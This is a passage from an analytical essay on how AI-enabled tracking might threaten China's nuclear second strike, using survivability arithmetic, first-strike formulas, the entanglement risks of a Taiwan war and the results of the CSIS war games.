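China could also send warheads by routes that the defences do not cover well. In 2021 it reportedly tested a glider that entered orbit before descending, which could approach the United States from the south, away from many American radars. Cruise missiles fly too low for the interceptors in Alaska to hit. These weapons would add to China's retaliation only if they were ready before a war and survived the first strike, so they would have to be as hard to find as its missile trucks and submarines.

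## Adding up what would survive

After an American first strike, China could retaliate only with the warheads its silos, missile trucks and submarines could still deliver. With the rough inputs below, about four warheads would reach the United States after a surprise attack in peacetime, and about 90 if China had already put its forces on high alert.

The sum multiplies four numbers for each type of weapon and then adds the types together:

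arriving warheads = warheads × share that escapes destruction × chance that the order gets through × share not intercepted

Glaser and Fetter (2016), in *Should the United States Reject MAD?*, break down an American damage-limitation strategy against China in the same way.

### China on normal alert and on high alert

The warhead numbers in the table are Kristensen and colleagues' estimates, but the percentages are illustrative, because the real ones are secret or unknowable. The table leaves out bombers and intermediate-range missiles, which cannot reach the US mainland, and counts China's submarines as being far enough north to be in range.

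| | Normal alert | High alert |
|---|---|---|
| Silo warheads that escape (of 221) | 1% | 5% |
| Truck warheads that escape (of 188) | 5% | 50% |
| Submarine warheads that escape (of 72) | 8% | 50% |
| Chance that the order gets through | 50% | 80% |
| Share not intercepted | 50% | 80% |
| Arriving from silos | 0.6 | 7 |
| Arriving from trucks | 2.4 | 60 |
| Arriving from submarines | 1.4 | 23 |
| **Total arriving** | **About 4** | **About 90** |

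On normal alert, most of China's trucks are assumed to be in garrison and most of its warheads in storage. The 8% for submarines is based on the assumptions that one boat in six is at sea and that there is an even chance the US Navy is following it. On high alert, crews have mounted the warheads, most of the trucks have left their bases and several submarines have sailed.

The total for normal alert could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more. Before interception, it is about nine warheads. The 44 American interceptors might stop nearly all of those if they came without decoys and hardly any if the decoys were good, so the 50% interception rate is a midpoint. The total also leaves out any missiles that surviving crews might arm and fire days later.

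The high-alert total is much harder to reduce. If AI helped the United States find missile trucks so well that only 10% escaped, about 42 warheads would still arrive. If only 10% of the submarine warheads escaped as well, about 24 would arrive. Even if the attack destroyed 99% of every type, about three warheads would arrive on average.

China would face a worse version of the same problem if it struck the United States first. Twelve American submarines carry about 970 warheads, or roughly 80 each. If China destroyed everything except one submarine at sea, and that crew had an 80% chance of receiving its orders, the United States would retaliate with about 65 warheads on average, before any interception.

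### Why perfection is so hard

Preventing all retaliation is far harder than reducing it. Suppose China has 100 launchers and the United States has a 95% chance of destroying each one, independently of the rest. On average 5 survive, and the chance that none does is:

0.95¹⁰⁰ = about 0.6%

If an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, one survives on average, and the chance that none survives is only about 37%. To have a 95% chance of destroying all 100, the attacker would need a 99.95% chance against each. If one missile in ten malfunctions, the attacker would have to fire four at every launcher, even if it knew exactly where each one was.

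These figures assume that each launcher's fate is independent, which is unrealistic. A spy who stole China's dispersal plan would expose every launcher at once, and a decoy that fooled the American software would probably fool it everywhere. The table compares independent attempts with two invented cases in which the launchers' fates are linked. In the first, the United States has an even chance of having the correct dispersal plan and destroying every launcher. Otherwise, it destroys 90% of them. In the second, the attack destroys every launcher 98% of the time, but a decoy design saves half of them the other 2%.

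| 100 launchers | Average survivors | Chance that none survives | Typical survivors if the strike is imperfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% each, independent | 5 | 0.6% | 5 |
| Even chance of a stolen plan | 5 | 50% | 10 |
| 99% each, independent | 1 | 37% | 1 or 2 |
| 2% chance that a decoy works everywhere | 1 | 98% | 50 |

An average is therefore a poor measure of the risk. Shared causes make a perfect strike far more likely than in the simple calculation, but they also make failure much worse. In the last row, a president would have a 98% chance of escaping retaliation and a 2% chance of facing 50 launchers.

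Weapons have proved both more and less vulnerable than expected. Noise exposed nearly all the Soviet Yankee-class submarines on patrol near the United States. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition carried out 1,460 strikes against Iraq's Scud missiles, but there is no evidence that it destroyed a single mobile launcher (Wu 2013, *Certainty of Uncertainty*).

Wu Riqiang, a nuclear strategist then at Renmin University in Beijing, also describes a possible weakness shared by China's missile trucks, because they could fire only from sites that crews had surveyed beforehand. In theory, an attacker who found and destroyed all those sites could stop the missiles without finding any trucks. Newer launchers may be less restricted.

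AI probably makes shared failures more likely, because the same software would examine every image. If one human analyst misses a well-hidden truck, a colleague may spot the next one, but copies of one program tend to make the same mistake. China can protect itself by relying on several kinds of weapon, since a breakthrough in tracking trucks would not help find submarines.

### Deterring with doubt

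China has never had assured retaliation by the standards the United States and the Soviet Union applied to themselves. Wu (2020), in *Living with Uncertainty*, built a simplified model of a nuclear exchange and applied it to China's force against the Soviet Union in 1984 and against the United States in 2000 and 2010. Wu found that China's ability to retaliate was "far from assured" and concluded that China sets a very low standard for effective deterrence.

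Wu defines assured retaliation as meaning that some weapons would survive and be used even if an attack came without warning while forces were on regular alert. A country can achieve this with a very large arsenal, very quiet submarines of which at least one is always at sea, silo missiles ready to launch on warning, or missile trucks that keep moving at random. China had none of these in 2010. Its missile trucks normally stayed in garrison or in underground shelters, where an attacker could trap them by collapsing the entrances.

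China relied instead on what Wu calls first-strike uncertainty, the chance that an attacker would suffer some retaliation. Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who oversaw the early nuclear programme, wanted only "the rudimentary means of counter strike". In 1983 Deng Xiaoping called the weapons symbolic in the long run. The idea also has Western supporters, including Denis Healey, a former British defence secretary, who said that a 5% chance of American retaliation was enough to deter the Russians, though it took 95% to reassure the Europeans.

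Wu thinks some doubts about whether a first strike would succeed are too small to deter it. In 1969, five years after China's first nuclear test, the Soviet Union threatened it with nuclear attack. Wu recounts that Washington and Moscow began to credit China with some ability to retaliate only after it deployed the DF-3, an intermediate-range missile, in the mid-1970s. Chinese leaders took longer to be convinced, because they also wanted their missile units to be able to launch independently.

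This gap in perception can help keep the peace. Each government knows its own weaknesses but has to assume the worst about its rival, so both have reason to be cautious. The gap also helps explain China's secrecy. The United States and the Soviet Union gave each other the coordinates of their silos under arms control treaties, whereas China regarded keeping its silo locations secret as part of its protection.

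Chinese writers do not consider equal numbers necessary either. CNA's *PRC Writings on Strategic Deterrence* (2023) describes their idea of asymmetric strategic stability, in which one side can be much stronger as long as neither can prevent the other from retaliating. The Chinese writers add that this stability lasts only if neither side undermines it.

It is hard to know how well deterrence by uncertainty has worked. Nobody attacked China in 1984, 2000 or 2010, but neither superpower had much reason to, so those years are weak evidence of what would happen in a war over Taiwan. China's leaders also seem less satisfied with relying on uncertainty than they once were. *China's Nuclear Rise* (Wieninger, 2025) cites a SIPRI projection that China could have about as many intercontinental missiles as the United States by around 2030. *Wargame Report* (Prawdzik, 2023) found that in two war games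 in 2022, a larger and more varied Chinese arsenal made China's ability to retaliate more survivable.

AI could reduce an attacker's uncertainty or add to it. According to an article from the Modern War Institute at West Point, AI will probably speed up the old contest between hiding nuclear forces and finding them, without ending it. The hiding side could insert false images into satellite data or send out underwater drones that imitate a missile submarine. A lead in this contest might be brief and hard for either government to measure, which could make leaders less willing to strike first.

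### The dispute over counterforce

Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, two American political scientists, have argued for 20 years that retaliatory forces are more vulnerable than most people think. Lieber and Press (2006), in *The End of MAD?*, used a model of a nuclear exchange to argue that the United States was close to "nuclear primacy", the ability to disarm Russia and China with a first strike. (MAD stands for mutual assured destruction.)

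Wu objects that they ignored uncertainty and unreasonably assumed the United States had perfect intelligence. Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces, argued in reply to a companion article that they had relied on questionable assumptions about the state of Russia's arsenal, according to CISAC, a research centre at Stanford.

The Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017) argues that nuclear arsenals have become more vulnerable to counterforce attack. It estimates that one American submarine-launched warhead had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90% chance by 2017. It also argues that better sensors were making hidden weapons easier to find, and that smaller arsenals gave an attacker fewer targets.

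The estimate for silos is convincing and fits the other evidence on accuracy. But the two scholars also wrote that powerful countries should still be able to protect their weapons, while weaker ones would struggle. In 2006 they described China's nuclear modernisation as "glacial". China's force has since grown enough to move it a long way towards the stronger group.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani think deterrence will probably hold. They told 80,000 Hours that an attacker must find nearly all of the defender's nuclear weapons at once, while the defender often needs only cheap countermeasures. Better technology would also take time to reach the armed forces, which have to test it and rewrite their plans. Leaders may hold back even when they have an advantage, as the United States did when it alone had nuclear weapons.

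Part of the disagreement is about how much of an enemy's arsenal a first strike must destroy to be useful. Winter-Levy described an academic view that destroying 90% achieves little, because the remaining 10% would still be devastating. Supporters of damage limitation, which has long been part of American policy, see a huge difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. AI could therefore make a first strike more attractive to them even if the strike would fall far short of destroying every weapon.

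Govind Pimpale, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, thinks a large AI lead could do much more to endanger nuclear deterrence. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale 2026) lists six things an attacker must manage together: prevent launch on warning, destroy the submarines, destroy the missile trucks, destroy the silos, intercept any surviving missiles, and overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons. Pimpale argues that cost is the main obstacle, and that AI could cut the cost of developing and building military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s.

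In a longer essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale estimates that a country with a sufficient AI lead would need two to five years to achieve this. A surprise attack in peacetime would be the most feasible, because only a few submarines would be in unknown positions. The normal-alert column of the table above covers this case, and China does badly in it even without an AI breakthrough. Kristensen and colleagues consider such an attack unlikely.

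### Research speed and factory time

Pimpale and Winter-Levy disagree mostly about timing. Winter-Levy thinks a first strike might work for a time if AI progress turns into military advantage faster than threatened countries adapt. Pimpale expects the leading country's research to advance faster than its rival's countermeasures, and factories to keep up with that research.

AI progress in 2026 supports Pimpale's forecast that AI will automate most research by the mid-2030s. If anything, that date looks late. Pimpale expected that in the early 2030s AI would complete software tasks lasting several days, but current systems already often finish work that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. They have also solved famous open problems in mathematics.

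Production has not sped up in the same way. The next American interceptor is running late. Construction of the first Columbia-class missile submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, according to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025).

Pimpale accepts that experiments would eventually limit how much AI can speed up research. If experiments and construction take 40% of a programme's time and thinking takes the other 60%, even instant thinking would make the programme only 2.5 times as fast. A ten-year interceptor programme would still take four years.

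The predicted fall in costs is also uncertain. Pimpale uses the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development make up 28–48% of their spending, and administration and sales another 21–22%. If AI eliminated all of these expenses, production costs would still be 31–51% of the original total, so overall costs would fall by a factor of only two to three. A tenfold reduction would also require cutting production costs by about 70–80%.

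A tenfold reduction in the cost of interceptors may be possible, since a satellite's star tracker can cost more than $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts. Pimpale envisages about 100,000 interceptors in orbit. They would cost about $430 billion at the prices Lair and colleagues assumed, roughly $4.3 million each including launch. A tenfold reduction would bring that down to $43 billion, which the United States could easily afford.

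But China would be working on countermeasures with its own AI. Pimpale estimates that the United States leads China in AI by about seven months, far less than the two to five years needed to build the weapons. By the time the interceptors were in orbit, Chinese engineers would probably have had more than a year with AI as good as the systems that designed the interceptors. The blog post *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* similarly concludes that the United States probably could not overcome China's deterrent even if it won the race to advanced AI, because China could use its own AI industry to improve its forces.

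That reassurance depends on the lead staying short. Pimpale thinks the lead could grow as AI speeds up its own development and governments stop secrets from leaking between companies. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* warns that a country could then find ways to defeat its rival's forces faster than the rival could change them. This is a serious problem for submarines that take a decade to build, but much less of one for decoys, netting or sending more trucks out of their garrisons.

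Software is the most likely source of a sudden advantage, because it doesn't have to be manufactured. Winter-Levy pointed out that China might never notice if the United States became much better at analysing data it already collects, whereas a huge network of satellites or underwater sensors would be visible. Such a breakthrough could cut the high-alert total from 90 towards 40 or 20 without warning. Getting it close to zero would probably also take new hardware, which would give China time to respond.

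### Trusting an untested plan

Lalwani asked whether a president would believe an AI system that claimed to know the location of every Chinese nuclear weapon. The answer matters because even a small doubt greatly changes the case for attacking. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for the gain that would make a first strike seem worthwhile, where *p* is the chance that it prevents all retaliation:

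gain needed = (cost of the attack + (1 − *p*) × damage if it fails) ÷ *p*

Ignoring the losses that even a successful attack would bring, an attack with a 50% chance of success is worth the risk only if the gain from success is at least as large as the damage from failure. At 90% the gain needs to be only 11% as large, and at 99% only 1%. Now suppose the software's estimate is 99%, but the president thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the software is badly wrong and the attack would fail. The overall chance of success is then 0.8 × 0.99, or about 79%, and the gain needed rises from 1% of the damage to 26%.

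The formula treats success as all or nothing, so it leaves out the appeal of losing two cities instead of twenty. It also assumes that waiting is safe, but a president who expected a Chinese attack within the hour would not believe that.

Testing could remove some of the doubt. American intelligence agencies could have the software predict where Chinese trucks were during peacetime exercises and check the results against other sources. To show with 95% confidence that it missed fewer than one truck in 100, they would need about 300 correct predictions in a row. Destroying 100 launchers reliably would require 99.95% accuracy, and showing that with the same confidence would take about 6,000 correct predictions in a row.

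Even 6,000 correct answers would show only that the software worked in peacetime, against the decoys and routes China was willing to reveal. The United States would also have to strike trucks, silos, submarines and command posts at once, which it could never rehearse against the real force. A cautious president would therefore want independent evidence, such as a human source confirming the software's reports. A president who trusted the software's own estimate of its accuracy would need much less persuading, but such estimates can be very misleading, as they were in the Air Force's experimental missile-recognition program.

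### What Russia's arsenal changes

An American president who disarmed China would still face Russia, whose arsenal is about as large as America's. Attacking China's 320 new silos with two warheads each and its 132 intercontinental missile trucks with eight each would take about 1,700 warheads. The United States has about 1,370 warheads ready on missiles, and the rest of its deployed force depends on aircraft, which would take hours to arrive. The attack would therefore need more fast-arriving warheads than the United States has ready, leaving none to deter Russia.

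If AI helped to locate the trucks so precisely that two warheads were enough for each, the total number of warheads needed would fall to about 900. America's submarines could just about supply that if every boat were in position, leaving the 400 Minuteman missiles for Russia. Using conventional weapons could reduce the number further. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that sensors, AI analysis and precise conventional weapons might together endanger mobile nuclear forces without any first use of nuclear weapons.

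The United States could ease the shortage by loading the warheads it keeps in storage, but this would take time, and Russia and China might notice.

Russia could also be drawn in by mistake. Minuteman missiles fired at China's western silo fields would fly over Siberia, and Russian officers would have only minutes to decide whether their own country was the target. Launching from submarines in the Pacific instead would reduce that danger, but Russia would still see a large nuclear attack near its border and might fear that it was next.

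To escape nuclear retaliation altogether, the United States would also have to be able to disarm Russia. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* considers Russia more exposed than China in the long run, because it has almost no AI industry with which to keep improving its forces. China could supply Russia with advanced AI, and would have a strong reason to if Russia's arsenal helped protect China's.

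## Tracing how doubt about retaliation leads to nuclear use

A government that doubts it could retaliate after a nuclear attack usually acts on that doubt long before any war. It can build more weapons, keep them on higher alert, or let more people fire them. Each step makes retaliation more certain, but the other side may mistake it for preparation to attack. During a war, the same doubt could lead either government to use nuclear weapons first.

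### What doubt leads to in peacetime

Building new weapons is the slowest response. Geist and Lohn (2018) describe an extreme Russian example in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* In 2015, Russian television showed a slide about a nuclear-powered underwater drone that would carry an enormous warhead across an ocean, steering itself much of the way. Geist and Lohn see the drone as a sign that Russian leaders worried about American counterforce weapons and missile defences, which Russia could not match.

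Raising the alert level is quicker. For China, it would mean taking warheads out of storage and mounting them on missiles. *Confronting Armageddon* (Cancian et al., 2024), a report on a series of war games, estimates that this might take a week for one warhead but about a month for the arsenal it projects for China in 2028. It also judges that China could not hide the process. Most of the teams playing China raised the alert level anyway, which worried the teams playing the United States.

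A government that doubts its command system may also delegate launch authority. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports on a war game with 580 players in 115 teams. The game put two countries with similar nuclear forces through two crises. It varied only whether a team's nuclear command network had a software flaw and whether the team could exploit one in the enemy's network. Teams that knew of a flaw in their own network tended to delegate authority or rely on automated launch, and were confident that this had solved the problem.

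### Why China is building more weapons

China's build-up is the obvious real case, but experts disagree about how much of it is explained by doubt about retaliation. Zhang thinks doubt is the main cause. On this account, China sizes its force against whichever country its leaders consider the main adversary. In the 1980s that was the Soviet Union, and once China could strike back at Soviet cities, it stopped building weapons and producing material for them. It had almost no ability to strike back at American cities, but the two countries were close to being allies. After 2011, China's leaders began to see the United States as the main adversary, and they settled the size of the new force during Xi's military reforms of 2015–16.

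Tong Zhao, a nuclear expert at the Carnegie Endowment, puts more weight on politics. In an essay that Semafor summarised, Zhao argued that Chinese leaders believed their country's apparent weakness was inviting American assertiveness, and that they wanted to undermine America's confidence in its "overall dominance". Zhao had already asked in a Carnegie Endowment (2024) paper whether China still sought only a stable nuclear relationship.

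The Pentagon pays more attention to what the new weapons could do in a war. Its recent reports conclude from Chinese military writings that China probably wants lower-yield warheads, which it would not need to threaten American cities. Some American officials go further and suspect that China is seeking parity or preparing to fight a limited nuclear war.

The pause in the 1980s is good evidence for Zhang's explanation, because a country that wanted nuclear weapons mainly for status would have had little reason to stop, although China was also poor and had other uses for the money. The 320 new silos fit all three explanations, since they give an attacker more targets, look impressive and provide more options in a war. Low-yield warheads would be better evidence for the Pentagon's view, but Cancian and colleagues wrote in 2024 that China had none in service. Fear that its nuclear forces would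 not survive an attack probably explains why China began the build-up and the form it took. That fear is a weaker guide to how China would use the force, or to whether reassurance would now be enough to stop the build-up.

If Zhang's dates are right, AI cannot have been an important cause at the start, because Beijing chose the scale of the force years before software could search satellite images as well as it can today. But AI gives China a reason to keep expanding the force, because one that seemed large enough in 2016 might be too small against better tracking.

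Zhao (2026), in *Untangling the Nuclear Knot*, explains why neither government thinks it is driving the competition. Chinese analysts judge whether a nuclear strategy is aggressive by asking whether it uses nuclear weapons against non-nuclear threats and whether it aims to win a nuclear war. American policy openly allows nuclear use against non-nuclear threats, and Beijing sees damage limitation as an attempt to win a nuclear war. American strategists expect China to threaten nuclear use if it is losing a conventional war, so they want options to counter that threat. Beijing sees those options as a danger to its second strike and builds more weapons, which gives American planners more targets to cover.

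### The arithmetic of striking first

In a crisis, fear can feed on itself. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two rational governments that each wanted peace could still talk themselves into war, because each feared what the other's fear might make it do. Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, gave a simple formula for how afraid a government would have to be. If the loss from peace counts as zero, attacking first looks better than waiting when:

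believed chance that the enemy will attack > loss after striking first ÷ loss after the enemy strikes first

Suppose an enemy first strike would kill 100 million people. If striking first would still lead to retaliation that killed 95 million, it would reduce expected deaths only if the chance of an enemy attack were above 95%. If striking first would cut the deaths to 30 million, that threshold would fall to 30%. A leader who believed the chance was 40% would expect waiting to lead to 40 million deaths on average, which is far fewer than 95 million but more than 30 million. Hardly any crisis would make a leader 95% certain of an attack, but a bad one could make a leader believe the chance was 40%.

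Schelling's feedback makes a low ratio worse. In an invented example, each government sees a 10% chance that the other will attack for reasons of its own, and then adds something because the other might attack out of fear. If it adds a fifth of the other side's fear, both settle at 12.5%. If it adds seven-tenths, both settle at 33%:

fear = 0.10 + 0.7 × fear, so fear = 0.10 ÷ 0.3 = 33%

Each government would fear an attack more if it knew that the other side gained a lot from striking first. A low ratio therefore raises fear and also lowers the threshold of fear at which a government would attack. With a ratio of 0.3, the second pair of governments would attack each other even though neither had wanted a war. Ellsberg noted that this interaction matters most when both governments have a low threshold.

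The threshold is not low for China, because even its best possible attack would miss the American submarines at sea. China would suffer enormous damage whoever struck first, so its ratio is close to 1 even if its own missiles are badly exposed.

The American ratio is harder to state. With the rough inputs used above for a Chinese force on high alert, about 90 warheads would reach the United States after an American first strike. If China fired all 481 of its long-range warheads first and 80% got through, about 385 would arrive. Measured in warheads, the ratio is 90 ÷ 385, or 0.23. Better tracking that cut the 90 to 24 would lower it to 0.06. But 90 warheads could destroy the largest American cities. A president who thought losing those cities was almost as bad as being hit by 385 warheads would face a ratio near 1 and have no reason to strike.

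The formula allows only two choices, waiting or an all-out attack, but a frightened government could also send out its missile trucks, telephone the enemy or use a single nuclear weapon as a warning. It leaves out the moral horror of starting a nuclear war. Ellsberg also listed ways in which deterrence could fail even when waiting was the better choice under the formula, such as sudden changes in a rival's situation, impulsive decisions and unauthorised acts by subordinates.

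Experimental evidence suggests that overconfidence is a bigger problem than fear. Schneider and colleagues found that players who believed they could break into the enemy's command network became overconfident and attacked its nuclear forces aggressively. Players who knew their own network was vulnerable did not rush to use nuclear weapons. The game dealt with hacking, not with tracking trucks or submarines, and its players were not risking a real war. Still, the result suggests watching the side that thinks it has an advantage at least as closely as the side that feels exposed.

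### Why partial erosion may be the most dangerous condition

Overconfidence can do the most damage when a disarming strike would almost work. No American president will attack China's second-strike force if it is plainly secure, and if China has completely lost that force, an American attack brings no retaliation. Between these two extremes, a president might wrongly believe that a strike would succeed.

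The table illustrates this with invented chances that a president would order an attack during a severe crisis.

| Chinese warheads that would arrive after a first strike | Chance that a president attacks | Average number arriving |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.1% | 0.09 |
| 24 | 1% | 0.24 |
| 3 | 10% | 0.30 |
| 0 | 30% | 0 |

Other numbers would move the peak, but it would stay somewhere in the middle as long as leaders became more willing to attack when they expected less retaliation. The risk to Americans is small in the top row because an attack is very unlikely, and zero in the bottom row because no retaliation reaches them.

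That conclusion depends on counting only the harm to the attacker. A nuclear attack that destroyed every Chinese weapon would also kill a great many Chinese people, and an attack is most likely in the bottom row. Partial erosion therefore carries the greatest risk of a war that ruins both countries, but not necessarily the greatest risk of nuclear war. China has also been in that condition before without being attacked. By Wu's account, its ability to retaliate was never assured between 1984 and 2010. The temptation to attack probably stays small unless a war or severe crisis has already made waiting look dangerous.

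Geist and Lohn argue that a system for tracking launchers "needs only to be perceived as capable to be destabilizing", and that a nearly effective one might be even more dangerous than one that works. They based their study on three workshops in 2017 with nuclear and AI specialists, who disagreed about whether AI could find a country's launchers. At one workshop, a group of mostly nuclear experts thought it could. Another group, which included a leading AI researcher, thought the target country could always fool the software.

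AI has improved far more since then than most people expected, but the argument is about what Chinese leaders believe, and disagreement among experts strengthens it. If specialists with no secrets to protect cannot settle the question, Chinese leaders cannot rule out that the United States has solved the problem.

Li warns that fear of tracking could lead China to send out trucks with warheads already mounted, and this could happen even if the fear were mistaken. China has worried about American tracking for years and still keeps most of its warheads in storage, so suspicion alone has not yet had this effect on a large scale. A war would give China much stronger reasons to take that step.

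### How a conventional war could look like disarmament

In a war over Taiwan, American commanders would want to destroy many things that also matter to China's nuclear forces. Analysts call this overlap entanglement.

| Likely American target | Conventional reason to attack it | Possible nuclear role |
|---|---|---|
| DF-26 missile launchers | They can hit American bases on Guam | Some may have nuclear warheads |
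| Submarines near China's coast | Attack submarines threaten American ships | Missile submarines use the same waters |
| Long-range radars | They help China see approaching forces | They warn of a nuclear attack |
| Command posts and networks | They direct the invasion | They may also carry nuclear orders |

Suppose that in the first week American aircraft and missiles destroy dozens of DF-26 launchers. AI helps find the launchers, so China loses them faster than it had planned for. A strike also disables a large radar, and then a missile submarine fails to report. Chinese commanders do not know whether the Americans sank it deliberately, sank it thinking it was an attack submarine, or never found it.

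Chinese leaders might see these losses as the start of an attempt to disarm China before a nuclear attack. If they already suspected that American software could follow their missile trucks, they would be less likely to believe a more innocent explanation. They might then send out the remaining trucks and start mounting warheads. American satellites would probably detect some of this, and officers in Washington would have to consider whether China was about to fire. They would also know that the trucks would soon be much harder to find. At that point an American president might consider a damage-limiting strike, and a Chinese leader might consider using a few nuclear weapons to make the Americans stop.

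In *Would China Go Nuclear?* (2017), the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge argues that Chinese leaders' beliefs about American aims would matter more than how many weapons China lost. Losing a small part of the force could lead to nuclear use if they thought the United States had gone from defending Taiwan to trying to disarm China or overthrow its government.

James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment, is more worried about warning and communication systems, including American ones. *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018) argues that an attack on them for purely conventional reasons could look like preparation for nuclear war, and could also persuade a government that it was about to lose its chance to limit the damage. According to Cancian and colleagues, for example, American officials have told their Chinese counterparts that attacking American early-warning satellites would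 cross a red line. Chinese strategists reply that the satellites are legitimate targets because they also help the United States attack conventional forces.

In *Dangerous Confidence?* (2019), Fiona Cunningham and Taylor Fravel draw on Chinese writings and interviews to report that Chinese experts doubt anyone could keep a nuclear war limited, and therefore expect both governments to avoid starting one. These views make a small Chinese nuclear strike less likely than the sequence above implies. But confidence that both sides will avoid nuclear war could also make Beijing less careful about the conventional moves that come earlier in that sequence.

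China also deliberately leaves some doubt about whether its no-first-use pledge covers a conventional attack on its nuclear forces. A research summary reposted in a defence forum's *China's SCS Strategy Thread* found that the main purpose of this ambiguity is to deter the United States from making such an attack. If the United States attacked those forces anyway, or hit them by accident, it would not know how close it had come to provoking nuclear retaliation.

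These arguments can be reconciled because Cunningham and Fravel describe what experts believe in peacetime, whereas Talmadge and Acton describe what leaders might infer while losing radars and submarines. Beijing might also be reading American intentions correctly, since some American analysts have proposed deliberately hunting China's missile submarines with conventional weapons, much as the US Navy planned to hunt Soviet ones in the 1980s.

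### What happened in the CSIS war games

CSIS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested many of these ideas in 15 war games. The Pentagon paid for the research, according to Cancian and Heginbotham's summary on CSIS's website, *Wargaming Nuclear Deterrence and Its Failures in a U.S.–China Conflict over Taiwan*.

Each game began with a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2028. The 85 players, who included military officers, former officials and academics, formed American, Chinese and Japanese teams and played the commanders in the region. Each turn represented three and a half days of war. The organisers varied how freely the United States could strike the Chinese mainland and whether China had low-yield nuclear weapons. Teams had to ask their national leaders for permission to use nuclear weapons. The organisers played those leaders and approved every request, but did not tell the teams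 beforehand that they would.

| How the game ended | Games |
|---|---|
| Ceasefire, with China withdrawing from Taiwan | 5 |
| Ceasefire, with China keeping part of Taiwan | 5 |
| Nuclear attacks on cities, with hundreds of millions of casualties | 3 |
| Chinese forces on Taiwan destroyed, with a return to the pre-war position | 1 |
| No settlement by the end of play | 1 |

Fear of defeat was the main cause of nuclear use. The invasion usually went well at first and then began to fail between the third and fifth weeks, as China lost its landing ships. Twelve of the Chinese teams reached this point, and seven of them chose to use nuclear weapons, typically between 12 and 30. The remaining case came from an American team that had lost so many ships and aircraft that it wrongly thought it was losing the war. (These counts leave out nuclear explosions high above the atmosphere, which a few teams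 used to disrupt electronics.)

The outcome depended heavily on the American response. In three of the seven games, American teams hit cities or targets inside them, and each time the war ended in mass destruction. Two American teams gave up and left China with part of Taiwan. Another attacked Chinese troops on the island with fewer than ten nuclear weapons, which led to a return to the pre-war position.

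Attacking China's nuclear forces did not work either. *What Wargames Reveal About Expanding the U.S. Nuclear Arsenal* (Cancian 2025) reports large-scale attacks on those forces in two games. Both times China still had enough mobile missiles to destroy several American cities and obtain a favourable settlement.

The games provided no support for the idea that attacks on entangled forces or strikes on the mainland drive nuclear use. This is evidence against the sequence described above, but it isn't strong, because only about a third of the games allowed American forces to strike targets with both conventional and nuclear roles. Even if such strikes had a 20% chance of causing nuclear use in each game, there would be a 33% chance that they caused none in five games (0.8⁵).

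The organisers also assumed that neither side had a secret way to disarm the other. Chinese teams therefore did not have to wonder whether AI had exposed their trucks and submarines, a doubt that would make the loss of a radar much more alarming. The games show what may happen when China trusts its second strike. Chinese teams reasoned that the United States was unlikely to attack their nuclear forces or cities as long as it could not disarm them, so they felt freer to use nuclear weapons around Taiwan. Second-strike assurance removes one reason to use nuclear weapons first, but a leader who fears losing power after a failed invasion would still have another.

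Cancian and colleagues did not estimate the likelihood of nuclear use, and nobody can infer it from seven games out of 15. The organisers approved every request because they wanted to see as many kinds of nuclear use as possible, whereas real political leaders would probably refuse some. Only about a quarter of the players on the Chinese teams were experts on China, and those experts tended to take the no-first-use pledge more seriously than the other players did.

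Other exercises had different results. In one of two run by the Center for a New American Security, the team playing China responded to attacks on the mainland by using a low-yield nuclear weapon on Guam (CNAS, 2023). The Heritage Foundation (2026), which has campaigned for more American nuclear weapons, concluded from its own exercise that a war over Taiwan would create strong pressure for nuclear use in the region, but that the two countries could avoid a large-scale exchange. The three CSIS games that ended in mass destruction are a reason to doubt that they could avoid one.

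### The record of caution

Leaders have been very cautious with nuclear weapons, even when they had a huge advantage, and this is evidence against all these routes. Nuclear-armed countries have fought many conventional wars since 1945 without using nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union threatened China in 1969 but did not attack, although China had hardly any means of retaliating. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States could deliver far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union, but President Kennedy chose a naval blockade over an attack on the missiles in Cuba.

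This is a strong argument against a surprise attack in peacetime. It also counts against the idea that vulnerability alone leads to war, because China was vulnerable in past decades and no war followed. It is less reassuring about a war over Taiwan, in which both countries would already have lost ships and aircraft and China's leaders might fear losing power. No nuclear-armed government has yet faced that combination, and caution failed most often under those conditions in the CSIS games.

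Leaders have also been cautious in the past partly because they did not know whether a strike would succeed. The general who would have led the air attack on Cuba told Kennedy that he could not guarantee it would destroy every missile. AI could weaken this caution by giving a president a precise, high-confidence estimate of a strike's success, whether or not the estimate was right.

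## Weighing the danger of a preventive attack over AI

A government can fear losing its ability to strike back years before anything threatens that ability. If Chinese leaders expected American AI to make their missiles useless by 2030, they would have a reason to attack while those missiles could still deter a heavy American response. That would be a preventive attack, meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, whereas a pre-emptive attack responds to a strike that seems imminent.

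A preventive attack over AI is unlikely in peacetime. The American lead in AI is short, and bombing a nuclear-armed country's data centres could start the war the attacker feared losing. An attack would be more likely during a war that had begun over something else, or if one government became convinced the other was about to pull far ahead.

### The reason to act early

Katzke and Futerman (2024) describe in *The Manhattan Trap* how the pursuit of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, could lead to a preventive attack. If the first state to build it could disable its rival's nuclear forces, the rival's deterrent would work only until the project succeeded, so the rival would have to attack before then. It might hope that a limited attack on data centres or chip factories would lead only to a limited war, because neither side would want a nuclear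 one. Hacking or conventional weapons could make the attack more tempting, since they seem less likely to provoke nuclear retaliation.

A leader who reasoned this way would be comparing two risks. Attacking looks better than waiting when:

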